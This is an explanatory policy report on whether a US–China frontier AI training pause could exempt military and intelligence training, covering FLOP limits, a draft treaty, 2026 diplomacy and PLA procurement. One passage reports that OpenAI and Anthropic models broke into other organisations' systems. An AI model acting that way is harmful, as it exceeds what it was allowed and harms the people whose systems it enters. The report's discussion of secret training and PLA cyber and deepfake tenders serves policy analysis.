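# Military exemptions from a frontier AI pause and China's suspicion of secret US training

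## What a frontier training pause would stop, and where Washington and Beijing stand

A frontier AI pause is a proposed halt to training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its advocates want researchers to learn how to control these models, and governments to write rules for them, before anyone builds stronger ones. Some would accept a slowdown at the leading companies, while others want a treaty led by the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place. As of early December 2026, no government has agreed to either.

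Companies build today's frontier models, so most discussion of a pause is about companies. But armed forces and intelligence agencies want the same technology, and a rule that bound only companies would leave them free to continue. A military exemption, or carve-out, is a rule like this or a gap in the rules with the same effect. A rival government deciding whether to stop its own work will want to know whether one exists.

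### What the proposals limit

In pre-training, a program adjusts a large model's billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts an enormous body of text and other data well. Post-training adjusts them further on smaller, more carefully chosen data, such as worked examples, human ratings or practice problems with answers that a computer can check. It turns a general base model into an assistant, a programmer or a specialist, and a defence agency could do it with classified material. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions, without changing its parameters. A training run is any computation that sets parameters, in pre-training or post-training.

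A pause on training would not stop inference. Every model that exists when the pause begins would stay in service, including those that militaries use.

Post-training used to be a small finishing step. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimates that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024. The firm projects that this share will reach 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%. If the projection is roughly right, a pause that counted only pre-training would miss most of the training these two companies now do.

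Proposals usually set the limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps in a training run. FLOP is a crude proxy for capability, which is governments' real concern. But engineers can calculate a run's FLOP in advance, whereas nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training. Frontier runs also require thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and inspectors can look for chips.

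The most detailed model of such a limit is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk. Their draft, published in November 2025, puts a US–Chinese coalition in charge and sets these limits:

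| Size of the run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | One week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | More than two years |
| Post-training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | More than ten weeks |

The last column assumes that an Nvidia H100, the chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity, performs about 10^15 operations a second in practice, roughly half its rated peak for low-precision work. The calculation uses 16 chips because the draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside sites monitored by inspectors. An owner within that limit could finish a small run in days but would need two years to reach the banned size.

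These limits are tight enough to rule out new training runs at the scale of models that were already public in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. They describe both models as near the frontier rather than at it. They chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and setting the limit too high could do enormous harm.

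A FLOP limit also becomes less restrictive over time. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If that rate held, a run at the 10^24 cap would in two years match what 9 × 10^24 FLOP achieves today. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that a computing limit alone does not pause AI development, even when it is set below common practice. To keep efficiency gains from weakening the limit, the draft treaty also restricts research on more efficient methods, which its drafters admit is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They also concede that some recent gains have come from letting a model compute for longer at inference, which a training limit does not restrict.

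The details of a military exemption matter more than the headline cap. An agency allowed to post-train existing models above the cap, or to run a few thousand chips outside inspection, would have an advantage that the treaty denies to everyone else. The draft explicitly exempts safe, narrow applications such as self-driving cars. It also lists covert state-backed projects inside member countries as one way the agreement might fail.

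### The US lead and the view from second place

How China would judge a pause depends partly on how far behind it is. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, puts US models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, citing a 2026 estimate by Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress. Scher and colleagues, using data from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, estimated in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would take "around six months" to catch up during a US-only pause. Both estimates compare models that outsiders can test, so neither would include a classified model on either side.

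The seven-month gap is about how long Chinese developers take to reach a level that American developers have already reached. If progress speeds up, the same gap in time means a larger gap in what the models can do. Qian, writing after the debate on slowing down had begun in earnest in September 2026, reports that Epoch's capability index still shows China "nowhere close to catching up", though many people in Washington believe otherwise.

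If the United States paused alone, China would catch up in about half a year and could then move ahead. If both paused on the same day and kept their word, US agencies and companies would keep using models about seven months ahead of China's for as long as the pause lasted. That would protect the US lead, so to China, agreeing to a pause may look like promising to stay second.

A freeze would also hurt the United States, which has more of the advanced chips and would lose much of the benefit of owning them if training were capped. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US technological lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal. A Chinese government that expected the gap to widen, for example because US companies were using AI to speed up their own research, could find a freeze attractive, while one that expected to catch up would have little reason to sign. This is an inference from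 the size of the gap, not documented Chinese reasoning.

The US promise to pause also matters more than China's, because a secret US run would extend the US lead, while a secret Chinese run would first have to make up the months China is behind.

Finke writes that signatories' incentives may "depend sensitively" on the gap, among other things. If the gap is wide and the leader cares most about the danger, Finke argues, the parties could tie the end of an agreement to whether the danger has really passed, even if that is hard to verify. A trailing state might well prefer a simple condition that it can check for itself.

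Many Americans see a lead over China as a condition for slowing down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead" that US companies hold over China, because slowing by more than that would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian concludes from US policy that the implicit answer is the larger, the better. By that standard, no lead would ever be large enough for a pause to begin.

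### The diplomacy of 2026

Pressure for a slowdown grew over the summer, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter that urged the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" but did not specify a mechanism. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments to discuss the question in their September talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the US side, had already said publicly on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Chinese state television wanted proof that any rules would bind US companies too.

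Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. The think tank describes the September talks on AI as a follow-up to that summit but names no AI commitment from May. The September summit at the White House produced the first concrete arrangements, although the two presidents arrived with different aims. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

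The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to adopt the American term. It adds that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

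In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to let the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not list limits on training among the dialogue's aims. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

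Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said in a television interview the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that the United States had to stay ahead in that competition.

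The evidence for this understanding is thin. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement from the talks included it. Rediff (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry used similar language and named no limits on military systems. It also describes a narrower precedent from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

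Bessent's wording also leaves the scope unclear. "Any military decisions" covers far more than "major military actions", and he did not say whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even on the most generous reading, the understanding governs how armed forces use finished models and places no limit on the models they may train.

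Trump was blunter about limits in his speech to the same summit, saying "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). After meeting Xi, he softened his tone and spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times, 2026). Moderate safety rules fall far short of a halt to training, and in the same days Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins".

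Trump and Xi have another chance to talk in Miami, where the G20 group of large economies meets on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to the Russian newspaper report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). But even modest military agreements take time. US and Chinese officers are still working on a memorandum to prevent accidents between their forces, and progress has been slow amid differing views within the US administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

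Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants member states to agree on an AI safety "pact" at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, suggests that he will probably begin with private talks rather than a public proposal this month. Few people know what the pact would contain, and he would need both Washington and Beijing to accept it.

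## How US defence and intelligence agencies could keep training during a pause

Nothing that the US and China have announced about military AI limits the models their armed forces may train. A pause on frontier training might leave US agencies the same freedom if it did not cover defence, exempted national security work, or rested only on a promise by companies, with no agreement between governments. In each case an agency could train a model itself or pay a contractor to do so. If a treaty did bind the agencies, they could break it in secret.

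| Route | Who would train | Whose chips | What outsiders would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty that leaves out defence | Agencies, or companies working for them | Government or company | That the work is legal, but little about the models |
| National-security exemption in a general rule | Mostly the companies that the rule binds in their other work | Mostly company | The wording of the exemption, but rarely how often agencies use it |
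| Voluntary company slowdown | Agencies, which have promised nothing | Government or rented | That no promise covers the agencies |
| Training under contract | Company staff with security clearance | Company, cloud provider or government | Perhaps that a contract exists, but not what the company is training |
| Secret breach of a treaty | An agency or a trusted contractor | Undeclared chips, or declared chips in hidden use | Nothing, unless spies or a whistleblower found out |

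The routes overlap, because an agency could use a contractor under any of the other arrangements.

### Treaties that leave defence out

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, and the United States signed it. The treaty requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't limit training, but its third article shows how negotiators exclude defence from an AI agreement (Council of Europe, 2024).

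Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the treaty. Article 3(2) covers national security, a broader field that includes intelligence work. A government "shall not be required" to apply the treaty there, on the understanding that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

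The research clause does not mention armies, but a pause that copied it would exempt all pre-training, which takes place before a model is available, and so would fail completely. The exemption is reasonable in a treaty about people's rights, because nobody is using the model yet, but a pause is meant to stop the model from being built.

The treaty's defence clause stems from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the Council's work (European Commission, 2025). Negotiators of a US–Chinese pause would have no such statute, so leaving defence out would be a deliberate choice, and each side could ask why the other wanted the exemption.

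The security clause can also apply to companies. According to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), the treaty's official explanatory report extends the exemption to all activities that concern national security interests, whatever type of body carries them out. The commentary calls this a blanket exemption and warns that unclear wording undermines legal certainty, which is a more serious problem because private companies play such a large part in developing AI.

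On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote. The United States was among the sponsors of the draft. The preamble limits the resolution to systems "in the non-military domain", which excludes military AI. The resolution covers every stage of those systems' lives, from pre-design to decommissioning, but Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and do not bind states.

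The UN General Assembly addressed military AI separately, adopting its first resolution on the subject on 24 December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The resolution, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, lists the same stages of development and use, and states that it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

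Together, the two resolutions treat every AI system as belonging to one domain or the other. A frontier base model could belong to either, because engineers can turn the same parameters into a programming assistant or a tool for choosing targets. If a pause used the same division, someone would have to classify each training run before the model had any use.

### Exemptions based on purpose

A rule can also cover everyone but exempt their defence work, as Article 2(3) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act does. It leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, whichever body they entrust with the work, and excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to ministries and companies alike, whether or not the system has been modified.

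The clause took shape in the final stage of negotiations between the EU's institutions, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. *Recital 24* of the Act's explanatory text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the military part by citing the EU's founding treaty and the special character of defence policy, which is subject to public international law.

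The word "exclusively" restricts military users very little. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies must follow the Act in its civilian business, but the army can still use the system for defence. Under the last part of Recital 24, reprinted by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, a system sold for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when someone uses it for military ones.

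If a US pause law copied this wording, a company could not start a large run for its own products, but it could start the same run for an intelligence agency, in the same building and with the same engineers. The law would apply again if the company later wanted to sell a civilian version, but by then it would have the trained model and whatever its staff had learned from the run. A purpose test works reasonably well for products, because regulators can see who uses them and how, but during training they can only go by the purpose the developer states.

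Even inside the EU, it is difficult to separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, and other laws may limit the exception, according to Verfassungsblog. European courts can settle such disputes over time, but a foreign government worried about a US exemption would have no court to go to and would probably not know that a particular training run had taken place.

If a treaty leaves out defence, a rival knows from the start that the other side's armed forces may train, and can decide whether to sign on those terms. But if a rule has an exemption based on purpose, the rival cannot tell when companies that appear to be bound are exempt.

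### Company promises and government contracts

A voluntary slowdown among companies would need no military exemption, because the government would not be party to it. If the leading companies agreed to stop large training runs, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could still start their own without breaking a law or a promise. The companies would also have to decide whether their agreement covered work for government customers. Unless it clearly did, a company could stop its commercial runs, keep training for an agency, and believe it had kept its promise.

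Defence contractors have already partnered with prominent AI companies to build military applications on frontier models, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Most of this work applies a finished model and needs little or no new training, but it brings AI companies and defence customers into the same projects.

The government could go beyond buying and take direct control of the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines this scenario in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. A government project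 could use these powers to take so much computing capacity that nobody else could carry out a frontier training run.

Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this would not require the government to nationalise the companies, though the effect could be similar. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act could support such a step, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on how likely the project is. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

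From abroad, a government project of this kind could look like a civilian pause. The companies would stop their own frontier runs, while the government kept training on their chips, probably with some of their staff. This could happen without any treaty failing, and the companies would be telling the truth when they said they had stopped.

Outsiders would have few ways to learn about training done under contract. An October 2023 executive order required companies to notify the US government when they planned to train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Even while it was in force, the order did not require companies to tell other governments, and the US government would be the customer for any secret contract.

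### A draft treaty that binds the agencies

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers the Pentagon as fully as it covers OpenAI, because in Article IV each state promises not to carry out training runs above the limits itself, and not to let anyone in its jurisdiction do so.

Article IV also applies to the medium-sized runs that need approval. Before one begins, the state must report it to the treaty's technical body and provide all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors may refuse or ask for changes.

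Inspection would be awkward for an agency that wanted to train on classified material. The draft's safeguards include supervised access, logs of who has seen what, protection against copying and the option of reviewing everything at the training site. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. Scher and colleagues list classified data among the material that these rules should protect. But the technical staff can refuse a training run if the state does not give them enough access, so an agency would have to show its secrets to an international body or give up the project.

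The technical body may, as an exception, authorise runs for activities that its director-general considers safe, such as safety testing or medical technology, and some of these runs may exceed the main cap. The United States and China can each veto its decisions. A US military run could qualify in principle, but only if the director-general judged it safe and China did not veto it.

No later article adds a military exemption. Article V limits undeclared chips regardless of who owns them. Article VIII bars states themselves from carrying out prohibited research on more capable AI. A military purpose would not excuse an unauthorised training run either, because Article II treats any run that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

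Article VII, on checking how chips are used, comes closest to a concession. It allows different methods for sites that are sensitive for national security, such as more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues explain that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want their data centres monitored at all, and that some of these centres may have nothing to do with AI, but they insist that somebody must still verify them. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about a group of AI chips, the owner must switch them off.

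They also admit that different rules for different sites could make the treaty less viable if states saw them as unfair. The country with more classified data centres would have more sites under lighter inspection, and its rival would likely complain about having to trust automated equipment in the places that worried it most.

A state also could not use the withdrawal clause to restart military training lawfully. Article XV lets a country leave after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, wording borrowed from older arms treaties. During those months it would have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable, and the remaining members could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence.

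Under a treaty like this, an agency would have to cheat to keep training. It could leave a cluster out of the declarations, or declare the cluster and lie about what the chips were doing. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that large, secret, state-run AI facilities probably did not exist, but warned that this might change as governments recognised the technology's strategic importance.

They also concede that a rival may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside military facilities, which is one reason the draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. The draft allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but these need the consensus of an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look bad but would not reveal what was inside the site.

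This is a proposal by Scher and colleagues, and no government has negotiated it. Its main use here is to show that a pause can be drafted without a military exemption. Defence ministries might resist it because they would have to accept checks on buildings that they normally keep closed even to most of their own government.

### What US agencies have now

How much each route matters depends on what the agencies could train. As far as is publicly known, they buy finished models from companies and do not build frontier models themselves.

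In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. These sums are small compared with what the companies spend on computing, and the agreements covered prototypes for military use, not the development of new frontier models. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of deploying the newest models in the military within 30 days of their public release. It also directed the department to include terms allowing "any lawful use" in its AI contracts.

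The 30-day goal depends on companies continuing to release better models. A pause would stop those releases, at least from American companies that obeyed it. The Pentagon would then have to accept the models it already had or find a way to continue training, so a pause would create demand for an exemption. There is little such demand while companies are free to train.

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was also discussing secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Unlike letting a finished model read classified documents, this post-training would store some of the information in the model's parameters, so each copy of the model would need the same protection as the documents.

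Agencies could also use government-owned computers. The Energy Department laboratories that design US nuclear weapons have long operated some of the world's largest supercomputers. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos laboratory. This let government scientists use the model but did not give them the means to build its successor.

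El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore in California, is the weapons laboratories' largest machine. It simulates nuclear weapons and contains about 44,000 AMD processors, each with roughly the arithmetic speed of an H100. If they worked as efficiently in training as H100s do, El Capitan would pass the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about six hours and reach 10^26, the old reporting threshold, in less than a month. The Energy Department has also announced a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer chips for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, which does mostly unclassified research.

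These calculations are optimistic because the weapons programme needs El Capitan for its own work, and engineers would have to adapt training software that most companies write for Nvidia's chips. Leading companies have also trained models with well over 10^26 FLOP. Still, the government owns enough hardware to break a strict pause without renting any, even if a run at today's frontier would take it much longer than it takes the companies.

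### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract dispute in early 2026 showed how much the Pentagon relied on one supplier, Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude was the Pentagon's most widely deployed frontier model and the only one then running on its classified systems, according to Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* (2026). Anthropic would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Trump administration wanted to use it without such conditions.

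Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hours later Hegseth declared the company a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security" and barred military contractors, suppliers and partners from doing business with it. He gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's technology. Dawn reported that by 12 March the Pentagon had confirmed that it had cleared Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, for use in a classified setting.

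Anthropic challenged the measures in court, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked them while the case continued. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation the Pentagon had made under a different law. The litigation concerned the government's power to punish a supplier, and neither ruling decided whether a company must train a model for the military.

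The dispute is nonetheless the best public evidence of how the two sides depend on each other. The Pentagon could not stop using Claude at once, even after declaring it a security risk. For a replacement, it chose another company's model rather than one of its own. A secret government model might exist, but the six-month delay would be hard to explain if that model could have done Claude's work.

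It also showed that a company can refuse a use it objects to, and that refusing may hurt the company. One company's refusal might not matter much if a competitor accepted the work. A company that had stopped training under a voluntary pause might face similar pressure to start again for the armed forces. This is an extrapolation, since the dispute was about the use of an existing model. But the administration's demand for "any lawful use" suggests that it would not readily let a company's safety promise limit what the military could have.

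### How far agencies could get alone

Agencies could get most of the military benefit of further training without a new frontier model. They could post-train an existing one on intelligence reports, radar data, past operations or the details of their own weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe a US command programme intended to collect and analyse battlefield information and speed up commanders' decisions. A model specialised for such work could be valuable even if it were worse than commercial models at everything else.

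The agency might not need a company's permission either. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and had published the parameters of many of them. Anyone can download one of the published models, put it on an isolated network and train it further. The draft treaty is based on the assumption that nobody can stop people from using these models, so its separate limit on post-training is meant only to prevent large modifications.

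That limit would severely restrict a legitimate military project but would be easy to exceed. A thousand H100s, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach 10^23 FLOP in a little over a day. An agency would also need some skilled engineers and good data, and American agencies can get both.

Training a new frontier model is much harder, mainly because few people have the skills to do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large amount of computing power to develop a frontier model. These figures are rough, and Luan's is one executive's opinion. If they are roughly right, an agency would have to bring in a noticeable share of a small group who mostly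 work for a handful of companies.

An agency would also need the AI companies' code and methods. A frontier training run depends on unpublished choices about data, on software that keeps thousands of chips working together, and on experience of what goes wrong. Companies guard this knowledge from competitors. Agencies could hire people who have it, but a new team would still need time to rebuild the tools, and several companies reached the frontier by doing this work repeatedly.

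Companies now use post-training to improve a model's general abilities as well as to specialise it. An agency might therefore raise the frontier without any new pre-training if it had a strong base model, enough chips, a large supply of practice problems that computers can check, and people who knew how to do this at scale. A treaty that exempted "military post-training" without a FLOP limit would allow agencies to try this.

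If every company really stopped, and its staff did not move to government work, US agencies could probably keep improving specialised models for years but would be unlikely to advance the general frontier quickly. This judgement is based on public information, and classified programmes could make it wrong. If a company trained models for the agencies under contract, or the government took over its staff and chips, the military frontier would be largely the same as the commercial one, because the same work would continue with fewer people allowed to know about it.

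## What the Chinese military wants from AI and what a pause would cost it

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also get their most capable general-purpose models from companies. A pause that bound only civilian developers would therefore affect the PLA. How much it would lose depends on what it wants AI to do and whether those tasks need better models than it already has.

### Intelligentized warfare

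Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation brought in modern machinery such as tanks, ships and aircraft, informatisation links it through networks, sensors and data, and intelligentisation adds AI and other emerging technologies. "Intelligentized warfare" is the PLA's term for war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions, weapons and command. The PLA is now working on the second and third stages together, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

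The idea first appeared in a Communist Party congress report in October 2017, when Xi Jinping told the 19th congress that the military should develop intelligent capabilities faster. The government wrote in its July 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, but admitted that the PLA had not finished mechanising and urgently needed better information systems. At the next congress, in 2022, Xi called for the integrated development of mechanisation, information systems and intelligent capabilities. The same formula appears in the five-year plan for 2021–2025 and in the guidelines that the Party leadership adopted in October 2025 for the plan that runs to 2030.

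These passages are short and general, and none sets a target for how powerful the models should be. The PLA's official deadlines are just as broad. It is supposed to complete basic modernisation by 2035 and become a world-class force by mid-century. Technologies such as AI "occupy an important place" in that goal, Qi Haotian writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a Tsinghua University essay collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues.

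PLA doctrine includes a concept called system destruction warfare, in which the PLA would try to paralyse an enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command posts that hold its forces together. In a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, AI would help the PLA find those weak points. The PLA must therefore collect and combine a great deal of data and act on it before the enemy can respond.

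### What the PLA asks suppliers for

The most detailed public evidence of what the PLA wants from AI comes from its requests to suppliers. Probasco and colleagues gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests that PLA units published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find the requests, had the model translate them, and then read many of them alongside the Chinese text. Their report covers sensing, command, targeting, communications, cyber operations and influence campaigns, and leaves most drones and robots for later work.

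Many of the requests concern detection. PLA units wanted software to recognise targets by combining video with satellite and radar images. At sea, they wanted AI to identify submarines from sonar recordings and to predict the water's temperature, saltiness and background noise, which affect how sound travels through it. Probasco and colleagues link this interest to American submarines, which are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan.

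The PLA sought systems for commanders that would gather news, social media posts and government data, map events and predict what might happen next. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many armed forces are developing such systems, but Probasco and colleagues think the PLA also wants them because it does not fully trust its officers' judgement.

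Units were surprisingly frank in their requests for cyber and influence tools. One wanted a network-defence platform that would hunt for intruders, lure them into decoys and trace them to their source. Another asked for an "intelligent deepfake system" with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, which operators could use to replace people's faces or create entire scenes. A third wanted to simulate social engineering, which means tricking people into revealing secrets or granting access.

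A request shows what a unit hoped to buy, but not what the unit received or whether the product worked. Probasco and colleagues saw no classified documents and no requests for major weapons. Other researchers cannot easily check their reading, because they left out references to individual requests and the requests are no longer online. They infer from the small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, that many of the projects were trials.

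The totals also depend on what counts as AI. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) lists 1,617 tenders that matched the Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence", out of more than 850,000 procurement records since 2020. CSET's number is much larger even though it covers just two years, and it includes data systems, virtual reality and smart manufacturing.

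*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a companion study from CSET, gives a better idea of spending because it covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards from the same two years. The 2,090 notices that state a value add up to $535.5 million, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. Secret projects must add to this, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much. The published contracts pay for things like translation software, drone simulators and data processing, and their total value is far too small to fund a series of frontier training runs.

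### How the PLA uses DeepSeek and Qwen

Most Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, do so for many of their models. A PLA unit can therefore use these models without the developer's help or knowledge, as a US agency could.

The PLA adopted DeepSeek's models soon after they became famous in early 2025. In March, the South China Morning Post reported that the PLA was using them in non-combat roles and exploring whether they could help in combat (FDD, *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties*, 2025). Reuters later found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*,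 Cheung and Lau (2025) counted dozens of tenders over six months and found that private companies had won most of the contracts to build the tools.

Some of the requests go well beyond office work. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted to connect DeepSeek and other large models to a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, with functions including "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Other units wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles, to analyse flight paths and to support "psychological attack" systems. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which McFaul and Bresnick wrote before a debate in the US Congress in April 2026, describes these requests.

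They also describe a PLA research laboratory that wanted 16 Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025, despite US export controls. It planned to use DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B to study how objects appear to electromagnetic and infrared sensors. These models have about 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek's full R1 model. The laboratory evidently thought models well below the frontier would be good enough.

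PLA units and defence companies seem to be adapting models too. *Artificial Eyes*, a 2025 study by the US security company Recorded Future, concluded that the PLA has very likely built intelligence tools on models from Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others, and probably prefers versions post-trained for intelligence work. The study based this partly on patents and contractors' claims, which are weaker evidence than seeing a tool in use.

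### Weaknesses that Chinese authors see

Chinese military researchers are less impressed by the PLA's progress than many Americans are. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, is one of the broadest reviews of their work. It covers all 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022 in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the articles' authors worked at military institutes, universities or companies. The Lancaster researchers read more than 800,000 Chinese characters and used software to count how often words appeared and which ones appeared next to each other.

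They found broad agreement that AI would transform warfare, and concern that China was innovating too slowly in the military field even though civilian AI was advancing quickly. One article describes military AI in China as "relatively lagging behind" and its use in training as "relatively weak". Some authors thought China was behind Israel and Russia as well as the United States in practical applications. The United States appeared in 90 of the articles and was mentioned more than all other countries combined.

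Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University argued in 2016 that a military could catch up in machinery by buying new equipment, and in information systems with time, but that one that fell behind in AI might never recover, because a war could come first. A pause would stop the other side from pulling further ahead, but it would also leave the PLA less able to close the gap, so Hu's argument could support either accepting a pause or rejecting one.

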